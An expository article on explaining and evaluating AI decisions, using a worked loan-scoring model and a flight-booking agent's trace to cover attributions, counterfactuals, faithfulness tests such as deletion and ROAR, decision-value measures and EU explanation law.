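# Evaluating explanations of AI decisions, and using them to monitor agents

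## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) decision tells a person why the system produced a particular result, such as a refused loan or a flagged medical scan. The study of such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its first systems date from the 1970s and 1980s, when programs reasoned with hand-written rules and could put those rules into words, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA. Many systems now learn from data instead, and their internal state can contain millions of variables. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out how hard it is to convey such a state to a layperson in a form they can reason with.

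### Models and decisions

A model here is a function that takes facts about a case (the features) and returns a number or a label. A decision is what the system then does with that output, and it can depend on other factors too. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a lender whose model estimates a rather high risk of default, but who decides to grant the credit because the interest rate is also high.

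Take a lender whose model has three features:

Score = 4 × income (in tens of thousands) − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years in job

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has been in the job for two years. The applicant's score is 12 − 10 + 4 = 6, so the lender refuses the application. The average applicant earns 40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and five years in the job, and scores 16 − 5 + 10 = 21.

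Anyone can read the loan model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. For models that nobody can read, researchers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines the finished model after it has produced its output, without changing it. The loan model doesn't need these methods, but it is useful for trying them out because one can check every result by hand.

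### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all approximate the model's output as a base value plus one score per feature. They then proved that only one way of choosing the scores, the Shapley value, satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, including that the base value and scores add up exactly to the output. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

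To compute it for the refused applicant, begin with the average applicant's score of 21 and swap in the real applicant's values one at a time. Income goes from 4 to 3 and the score falls to 17. Missed payments go from 0.5 to 1 and it falls to 12. Years in job go from 5 to 2 and it falls to 6. In general the size of each drop can depend on the order of the swaps, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

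φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their average values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The loan model is additive, meaning no feature changes the effect of another. Every order therefore gives the same drops, and the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average).

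| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 × (3 − 4) = −4 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 1 | 0.5 | −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 × (2 − 5) = −6 |
| Score | | 6 | 21 | −15 |

The attributions sum to −15, exactly the gap between 21 and 6. (A reader who looks up the linear formula in Lundberg and Lee will find the model's constant term printed as the base value. That constant is 0 here, and 0 − 15 is not 6. The sum works only with the average score as the base, which is also how they define the base value elsewhere in the same paper.)

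These attributions depend on using the average applicant as the point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every additive attribution needs a reference point, stated or not. If the applicant is compared with a row of zeros instead, the attributions become +12, −10 and +4, and income, which had counted against the applicant, becomes the largest item in favour. Both sets of numbers are correct. US credit law obliges lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), they generally find those reasons by comparing the applicant with the population average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also treats the average as a reasonable baseline for linear models, but cautions that it may describe a case that never occurs.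 For example, the average could include half a missed payment, which no real applicant can have.

Correlated features complicate this. Suppose that people who stay longer in a job also tend to earn more. The calculation above ignores this and changes one feature while holding the others fixed. Another version of the Shapley value uses the score one would expect after learning only some of the applicant's features, so income also carries information about years in the job. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that this version gives the same simple formula when the model is linear and the features are independent. Without independence, the two versions can disagree, and the second can give a feature the model never uses as much credit as one it does use.

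### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. For the applicant above, raising income from 3 to 4 brings the score to 16 − 10 + 4 = 10, and the lender approves.

Other changes would also have reversed the decision. Two more years in the job bring the score to 10, and a record without the missed payment brings it to 16. Wachter and colleagues take the ideal counterfactual to be the smallest change that gives the other outcome, but they leave open how to measure the size of a change, and it isn't obvious whether 10,000 more in income is a smaller change than two more years of employment. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative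 than the single closest one. But some counterfactuals are useless as advice. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) makes this point about late payments, which applicants can't change because they are in the past.

A counterfactual also describes only the lender's system, not what would happen in the applicant's life. If the applicant can earn 40,000 only by changing employer, their years in job go back to zero and their new score is 16 − 10 + 0 = 6, the same as before. Wachter and colleagues propose changing income and career together in such cases, so that the counterfactual describes a situation that could happen.

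The attributions explain why this applicant scored 15 points below the average applicant, while the counterfactual identifies what would have turned the refusal into an approval. If the lender raises the approval line from 10 to 20, the attributions remain −4, −5 and −6 because they explain the score, which has not changed, but the income needed for approval rises from 40,000 to 65,000.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed small systems in which the difference is starker. One approves when the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC reaches 1, where each letter is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three features present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C has the largest attribution but doesn't affect the decision, because the score without it is still 2. Computing the Shapley values on the decision instead of the score fixes this,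 giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a second system, which approves only when A and B are both present, gets the same values. Removing either A or B is enough to lose the approval in that system, while the first system still approves unless both are removed.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not criticize attribution methods for this, since the methods were not designed to explain decisions. A counterfactual also leaves things out. The applicant who hears only about income never learns that the missed payment and the short time in the job lowered the score more, relative to the average, than income did.

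### Examples and written reasons

An example-based explanation presents other cases. The lender could show the applicant two earlier customers with the same income and the same missed payment as the applicant. One had been in the job for three years, scored 8 and was refused, while the other had been in the job for four years, scored 10 and got the loan. Some methods instead look for a prototype, a case that represents a whole group. The recipient has to work out what the cases have in common, and a single prototype can contain much more information than a single feature, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

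A written rationale gives the reasons for a decision in ordinary language, such as "We declined your application because you have been in your job for a short time and recently missed a payment." Wachter and colleagues reproduce an example from the literature on expert systems, in which a program explains that it recommends a tax cut because its rules require high inflation and a trade deficit, and both conditions hold. That rationale restates the rule that produced the recommendation. A language model, a program trained to produce text, can also write a rationale for its own output, but the link between the two is much looser. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, warn that such text may persuade and still mislead, because nothing guarantees that it reflects what drove the output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness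 is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model, because it can't be judged from the text alone.

### When the system acts over many steps

The lender's model produces a single output. An agent pursues a goal over several steps by observing, choosing actions and using tools. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines AI agents in much the same way and adds that they have a degree of autonomy. Most current agents are built around a language model. Suppose a user asks such an agent to book a refundable flight for 12 May.

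| Step | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | It has the right date and the condition |
| 2 | Searches for flights on 21 May | A list of flights for the wrong day |
| 3 | Picks a fare without checking that it is refundable | The fare happens to be refundable |
| 4 | Receives a booking summary | The summary shows 21 May |
| 5 | Pays | Nobody can recall the payment |

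The traveller can claim a refundable fare back afterwards, but that is a separate transaction, and the flights on 12 May may be full by then. The mistake at step 2 spoils the result. The missing check at step 3 does no harm, but only by luck, and someone who looked only at the finished booking would never discover it. At step 4, the agent has all the information it needs to notice the wrong date before the payment goes through.

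The thing to explain is now the trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations that makes up the run. Chaduvula and colleagues write it as (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T). At step 2, the state includes the user's request, the action is a search for 21 May, and the observation is the list that comes back. A feature attribution for that single action could still show which words of the request influenced it, but not why the agent went on to pay after seeing the summary. The decision to pay depends on what the agent had in memory and what else it could have done at that point.

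An execution trace is the stored record of a trajectory. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) lists its typical contents: the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, identifiers and some intermediate states. The trace of the flight booking proves that the agent searched for 21 May but does not show why 12 became 21. If the agent wrote down its reasoning as it went, the trace may contain a reason, but this is again a written rationale, which may not be faithful.

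### Who wants explanations

Developers want to find and fix faults, whether in a model's weights or at step 2 of a booking. People who use AI advice have to decide when to follow it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study in a radiology department where AI recommendations slowed the doctors down. The advice often conflicted with the doctors' own judgement, they could not see what it was based on, and they often relied on their own diagnoses instead. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for the people a decision affects: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different one next time.

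People who supervise agents need the explanation while they can still act on it, which for the flight means before step 5. When an agent strays from the user's goal, people usually abort the run and start again, according to *From Watching to Steering* (2026). The paper presents a tool that lets people inspect a coding agent's trace and intervene partway through. According to Vineis and colleagues, most work on traces has served developers and neglected regulators, the organisations that deploy agents, and end users.

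An explanation made for one of these groups can fail another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who give managers an attribution, in the form of a ranked list of influential variables, and believe they have been transparent. But the managers want a counterfactual explanation, which would tell them how the prediction would change if they intervened.

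### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, and much of the later literature uses their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, on their real task or a shortened version of it. A lender could have its loan officers review applications with and without the explanations and count how many wrong decisions they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanations with ones that human colleagues provide. Such studies take a lot of time and money, but they test directly whether the explanation serves its purpose.

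Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. For the refused applicant, the correct prediction is "refuse", whether or not refusal was wise. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to approve the applicant.

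Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions. By that measure, "raise your income to 40,000" scores better than the three attributions because it mentions one feature instead of three, but this doesn't show that applicants understand it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The term's meaning has since broadened. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses it for checks of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model and has little to do with brevity.

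Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the claim match the test, so a paper that says its explanations help loan officers should test them with loan officers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, cites an earlier review's estimate that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations involve human subjects. Application-grounded studies are rare in language processing, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* attributes this to the time they take and to how closely each is tied to a single application.

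## Deciding what an explanation has to achieve

An explanation can serve one purpose well and another badly. For example, telling a refused loan applicant that they would have qualified with an income of 40,000 gives them a target. But a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the refusal learns only how far the applicant fell short, not whether the refusal was a mistake.

Mueller and colleagues cite a 2016 psychological study showing that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation. An evaluator therefore has to settle who will receive the explanation, what they will do with it, what counts as success, and what they would have had without it before measuring anything. It helps to write these down as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Loan officers who see the three attributions will catch more of the model's mistakes than officers who see only the score,"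 or "Refused applicants who read the counterfactual will know better what to change than applicants who get a standard letter." The same lender could find the second claim true and the first one false.

Some complaints can't be answered by explaining the model. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its workings fit with a legal or moral code. An applicant who thinks it's unfair to consider years in a job at all wants the lender to justify the rule, and an attribution of −6 doesn't do that.

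### What people look for in an explanation

Researchers in explainable AI have mostly relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. Miller (2017) objected to this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four findings from them.

The most influential idea is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the general form as "Why P rather than Q?" and note that people often leave Q unspoken. The refused applicant could have several foils in mind, and each needs a different answer from the same model.

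| Why did the lender refuse me... | Comparison | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| when it approved me last year? | Same income, no missed payment, one year in job: score 14 | The missed payment (−10), partly offset by the extra year in the job (+2) |
| when it approved my neighbour? | Same income, one missed payment, four years in job: score 10 | Two fewer years in the job (−4) |
| when the average applicant gets a loan? | The average applicant: score 21 | Income (−4), missed payment (−5), years in job (−6) |

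If a lender sends the last answer to someone who asked the first question, the answer is true but doesn't address what that person asked. An evaluator who tests explanations on people needs to know, or decide, which foil those people have in mind.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg point out that someone who only has to explain the difference between two cases doesn't need to know every cause of either. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that people ask such questions when an event surprises them, so the foil is usually what they expected. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could cope even if they were. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because many people who receive explanations do have a particular foil in mind.

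Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly unlimited number. A lender could list all three features of the loan model, but with 300 features it would have to choose which to mention. Cognitive biases influence how people choose, and a lender that picks the causes its customers expect to hear may pick ones that barely affected the decision.

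Another finding is that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. An applicant who is told that "customers who are new to a job default more often" may still wonder why, and according to Miller such a generalisation satisfies people only if it comes with a causal explanation. This is awkward for the lender, because a model can learn the pattern from past loans without learning anything about its cause. An employee could suggest a cause, for instance that firms lay off their newest staff first in a downturn, but even if that were true, it wouldn't describe anything in the model.

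Lastly, explanations are social, because the explainer adapts them to what they think the listener believes. An applicant may need to hear that missed payments lower the score, while a loan officer doesn't. Mueller and colleagues draw a related warning from Grice's work on the norms of conversation. If someone explains something the listener already understands, the listener may wrongly conclude that they hadn't understood it.

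Most of the evidence for these findings is about people explaining things to people, so the findings may not fully carry over to machines. Miller applies them to AI because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is a sensible starting point, though a study of a particular system could find otherwise. The larger limitation is that the findings describe what people ask for and accept, and people can accept a false explanation.

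### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) asks researchers to state whether they are testing faithfulness or plausibility, because many papers don't clearly distinguish the two. The loan case shows that an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose the lender's letter reads, "Your income does not cover the repayments on a loan of this size." Most applicants would accept that. But the model has no feature for loan size or repayments, so the letter is plausible but unfaithful. An applicant who believes it and asks for a smaller loan will score 6 again.

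Now suppose the letter reads, "One missed payment counts against you as much as losing 25,000 of yearly income." This is correct, since a missed payment subtracts 10 points and every 10,000 of income adds 4. The explanation is faithful but implausible, because many applicants would take it for a misprint. It may still be more valuable than the other letter, because a developer who reads it might conclude that the weight on missed payments is wrong.

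Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes to be the program's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also say that researchers cannot establish faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

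Explanations that improve people's decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers with heat-maps, which highlight the words in a text that supposedly mattered most. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will distrust answers that come with highlighted commas, so they will catch more mistakes, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A company that only wants its staff to catch mistakes might be happy with this system, but the heat-maps wouldn't help a developer repair the model.

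Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is unrealistic to expect perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and someone will always find an input on which the two differ. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. How much is enough also depends on the purpose. A letter that mentions the years in the job and the missed payment but leaves out income might be enough for an applicant who wants the main reasons, but not for an auditor checking how the model treats low earners.

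### What an explanation is worth to a decision

When an explanation is meant to improve a decision, its value can be quantified. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it could increase the expected payoff. The evaluator first specifies the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff for each combination of action and state. For a loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse the loan, the states are that the applicant would repay or default, and the payoffs are the lender's profits and losses.

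For a simple illustration, take yes/no cases in which every correct answer is worth the same. The AI is right in 80% of them. An explanation flags 25% of the cases, and in those the AI is right only 35% of the time. In the remaining 75% it is right 95% of the time. The figures are consistent:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 95% = 8.75% + 71.25% = 80%

A user who always follows the AI gets 80%. But with only two possible answers, an AI that is right 35% of the time is wrong 65% of the time, so the user should reverse the flagged answers:

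0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 95% = 16.25% + 71.25% = 87.5%

The flag could therefore raise accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points. If real users reach 82% with it, they have gained 2 of those 7.5 points, or about 27%. Someone who read only that accuracy rose from 80% to 82% couldn't tell whether the flag contained little useful information or people made little use of it. Here people missed most of the possible gain, so training them might help more than redesigning the flag.

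The value also depends on what the user can do. In a variant of the example, the AI is right in 60% of the flagged cases and about 87% of the rest, which still makes 80% overall. The flag correctly picks out the riskier cases, but it is worth nothing if the user can only follow or reverse the AI's answer, because reversing an answer that is right 60% of the time makes things worse. If the user can also pass a case to a colleague who is always right, but whose time is valued at 0.3 of a correct answer, passing on a flagged case yields 0.7, compared with 0.6 for following the AI. The same flag then raises the expected payoff from 0.80 to 0.825, a gain of 2.5 points.

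What could an explanation add for an ideal reasoner? Guo and colleagues prove that the answer is nothing, provided that the reasoner already has the input and the model's prediction. Their ideal reasoner knows how often each combination of information goes with each state of the world, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Writing X for the input features, Ŷ for the prediction, Z for the explanation and R for the expected payoff, the result is:

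R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, by which processing a piece of information can never make it more valuable for a decision. A program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation contains nothing about the world that those two lack. If X includes everything that the model uses, the prediction adds nothing for the ideal reasoner either. In the illustration, a reasoner with the full details of each case could work out which ones the explanation would flag and would score at least 87.5% without it. The 7.5 points are the gain for someone who sees the AI's answer and the flag and can't draw anything more from the case. (The result doesn't cover a comment from a colleague who has met the applicant, because that brings in new information.)

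Anyone who expects an explanation to help assumes that people fall short of the ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe several ways they might. Some people read the input badly, and may find a short list of important features easier to use than a long application form. Others have sound beliefs but choose erratically, and comparing the highlighted features with what they know can help them judge whether the AI is right in a particular case. A third group knows nothing about the subject or the AI's track record. An attribution can't help them because they can't tell a sensible one from a strange one, so they need a direct statement, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

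Guo and colleagues turn this into three quantities. The first is the most anyone could gain from using the information in each case, compared with treating all cases alike. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide on their own. The third is how much people actually gain when they receive the explanation. An evaluator can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation, and if little is left to gain, the study isn't worth running.

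They applied this to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, and heat-maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had missed, and they changed accuracy by between -2 and +1 percentage points. A pilot without explanations would have indicated beforehand that they were unlikely to help much.

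In the hotel data, even heat-maps that highlighted words at random improved participants' accuracy, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg. The gain was 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for the real heat-maps. It isn't clear why random highlights helped. But someone who took the 10-point gain as evidence that the real heat-maps were faithful would have to explain why random ones produced a similar gain.

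Applying this account requires information that an evaluator may not have, including the true state of the world. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Guo and colleagues face the same problem in an example about biopsies, since a doctor who skips the biopsy doesn't learn whether the patient had the disease. They handle it by assigning a fixed payoff to skipping. The payoffs may also be uncertain. Doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients, for instance. Guo and colleagues address this by calculating the value under a family of payoffs and reporting the worst case.

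Rich inputs such as X-rays cause another problem. No two are identical, so an ideal reasoner with a limited set could match every image to its outcome and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs. Participants should then work with the grouped information too, because otherwise they may see more than the ideal reasoner does and could beat what was meant to be an upper limit. People can also know things that aren't in the data, as a loan officer does after an interview. Guo and colleagues handle this by adding people's own decisions to the ideal reasoner's information, as a rough stand-in for what they know. In the paper's last demonstration, about detecting whether someone trained a model on toxic comments, a language model made the decisions and no people took part.

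The evaluator also has to choose whose payoff counts, except where the law already specifies it. The lender wants profitable loans, while the refused applicant wants to find out whether the lender made a mistake. The mathematics works with either payoff.

### What European law requires

Four articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with explanations, and they concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The Act calls whoever develops a system the provider and whoever uses it the deployer, so a bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer.

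| Article | What it requires | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events (logs) while it operates | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supplies instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it | 2 December 2027 |
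| 86 | The deployer gives an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements | Probably 2 August 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the requirements for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

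The start date of Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 12 to 14 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general start date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged, should apply to it. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027, but a cautious lender would prepare as if it already applied.

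The four articles call for different evaluations. Logs let people reconstruct what a system did, and an evaluator can check whether they are complete, but complete logs don't show that anyone understands them. Article 14 is about what the people overseeing a system can do, so it has to be evaluated with studies of human oversight. Article 86 is for the person affected by the decision. None of the four articles specifies an explanation method or a minimum score for explanations.

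Lenders already have duties under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case noted that the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It saw clear signs that what the agency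 had told her was contrary to the facts.

The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. It described a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, which amounts to requiring faithfulness. But the explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the Court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, among other things, but by the Court's reasoning even an accurate formula would not be enough on its own.

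The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says one appropriate form of explanation could be to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does something close to this. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The person affected may therefore never see enough to check the explanation, so somebody with access to the model has to check it for them.

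### Matching the outcome to the purpose

Each purpose below has its own outcome to measure. The last column shows whether the evaluator should also test faithfulness, since success on the outcome doesn't always establish that the explanation is faithful.

| Purpose | Who uses the explanation | Outcome to measure | Test faithfulness too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a model | Developer | How many known faults the developer finds and fixes | Yes, as an unfaithful explanation points to the wrong fault |
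| Follow or overrule AI advice | Loan officer, doctor | Payoff of the decisions with and without the explanation, with separate results for when the AI is right and wrong | Only if the study claims that users learn how the model works |
| Understand a model | Anyone who works with it | How well people predict its output on new cases | Yes |
| Contest a decision | Applicant, adviser | Whether people recognise wrong decisions and can say what was wrong | Yes, as EU law asks for the procedure actually applied |
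| Get a different decision next time | Applicant | How many people can make the suggested change, and whether the model then approves them | Yes, for the change that the explanation names |
| Find the error in an agent's run | Developer | Whether people identify the right step, and how long they take | Yes |
| Keep watch over an agent | Supervisor | How many harmful actions the supervisor stops in time, and how many harmless ones they stop by mistake | Yes, if the supervisor relies on the agent's stated reasons |

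## Checking that an explanation matches the model

A counterfactual explanation is easy to check. If the refused applicant's letter says that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, the evaluator enters 40,000, changes nothing else and sees whether the model approves the loan. Attributions are harder to check because they cover every feature at once. Anyone can compare them with the loan model's formula, but when nobody can read the model, an evaluator has to change the input or the model and see whether the explanation fits the result. None of the tests below needs human participants.

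### Deleting and inserting features

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance and records the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If the attribution is right, the probability falls quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. They wanted tests that don't depend on where people think a model should look. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would lose marks when compared with boxes people drew around the cars.

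Deleting a feature requires replacing its value with another one. For the loan applicant, we can use the average applicant's value. The attributions were −6 for years in job, −5 for missed payments and −4 for income.

| Order of replacement | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first: years, missed payments, income | 6 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Least important first: income, missed payments, years | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

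The decision being explained is a refusal, which a low score supports, so deleting the right features should raise the score. Both orders end at 21 because by then all the applicant's features have been replaced with the average applicant's. The score rises faster with the first order, which supports that ranking. It ranks years in job as the feature that held the score down most, and if that is correct, replacing it first should give the largest gain. In this model, no other order gives a higher score at any step. An evaluator who recorded only the decision would miss the difference between the two orders, because scores of 12 and 10 both reach the approval line of 10.

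Insertion works in the opposite direction, starting from the average applicant's 21 and putting the real values back. Doing this in order of importance gives 21, 15, 10, 6, and doing it in reverse order gives 21, 17, 12, 6. In this test, a faster fall indicates a better explanation.

The choice of replacement can change the result, even for the same model and applicant. With zeros instead of averages, the ranking that did best above gives 6, 2, 12, 0. The order missed payments, years, income gives 6, 16, 12, 0, which is much better. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models generally, one group of attribution methods gets the best deletion score when zeros replace the features, and a different group does when random noise is added. They also ran more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily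 on the replacement. A researcher could therefore pick the replacement that favours their own method.

The altered input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. The loan formula can handle half a missed payment, but a more complicated model trained only on whole numbers might respond unpredictably. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can label an oval patch of pixels on a plain background as a balloon. Insertion is especially prone to this problem because it starts from an artificial image. Picard and colleagues found that insertion's rankings depended less on the choice of replacement than deletion's did, but that 80% of its score came from images far from the natural ones. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

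Common tests of this kind also measure a blend of how correct, how compact and how complete an explanation is, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Suppose one letter names only the years in the job and another names all three features. Replacing the named features raises the score by 6 for the first letter and by 15 for the second, so the second looks more faithful, though both are accurate. Comparing only explanations of the same length avoids this. An explanation's shape can also affect how it scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharply focused image explanations, while insertion favours spread-out ones.

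### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unfamiliar inputs by training new models on them. Their procedure, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, for example 30%, with the average colour.
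3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

Hooker and colleagues tested a classifier that was right on 76.68% of the test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained model still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the original classifier was trained on, not from missing information. When they ranked pixels by attribution instead, several popular methods did no better than the random ranking.

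They also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed and the informative ones started to be removed too.

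Because the model is retrained, the test no longer examines the one that someone wanted to explain. If income and years in job are correlated in the lender's data, a retrained model can use whichever feature remains in place of the one removed, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the original model relied on the removed feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing at several levels of removal. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves give the retrained model useful information.

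The test also gives better scores to certain shapes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. The retrained model was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% of the time when they removed a randomly placed rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as a better score, so the rectangle scored far better even though neither method used any information about the model. The researchers then blurred real attributions before testing them. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of the test meant to reduce such distortions.

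### Comparing with a known answer

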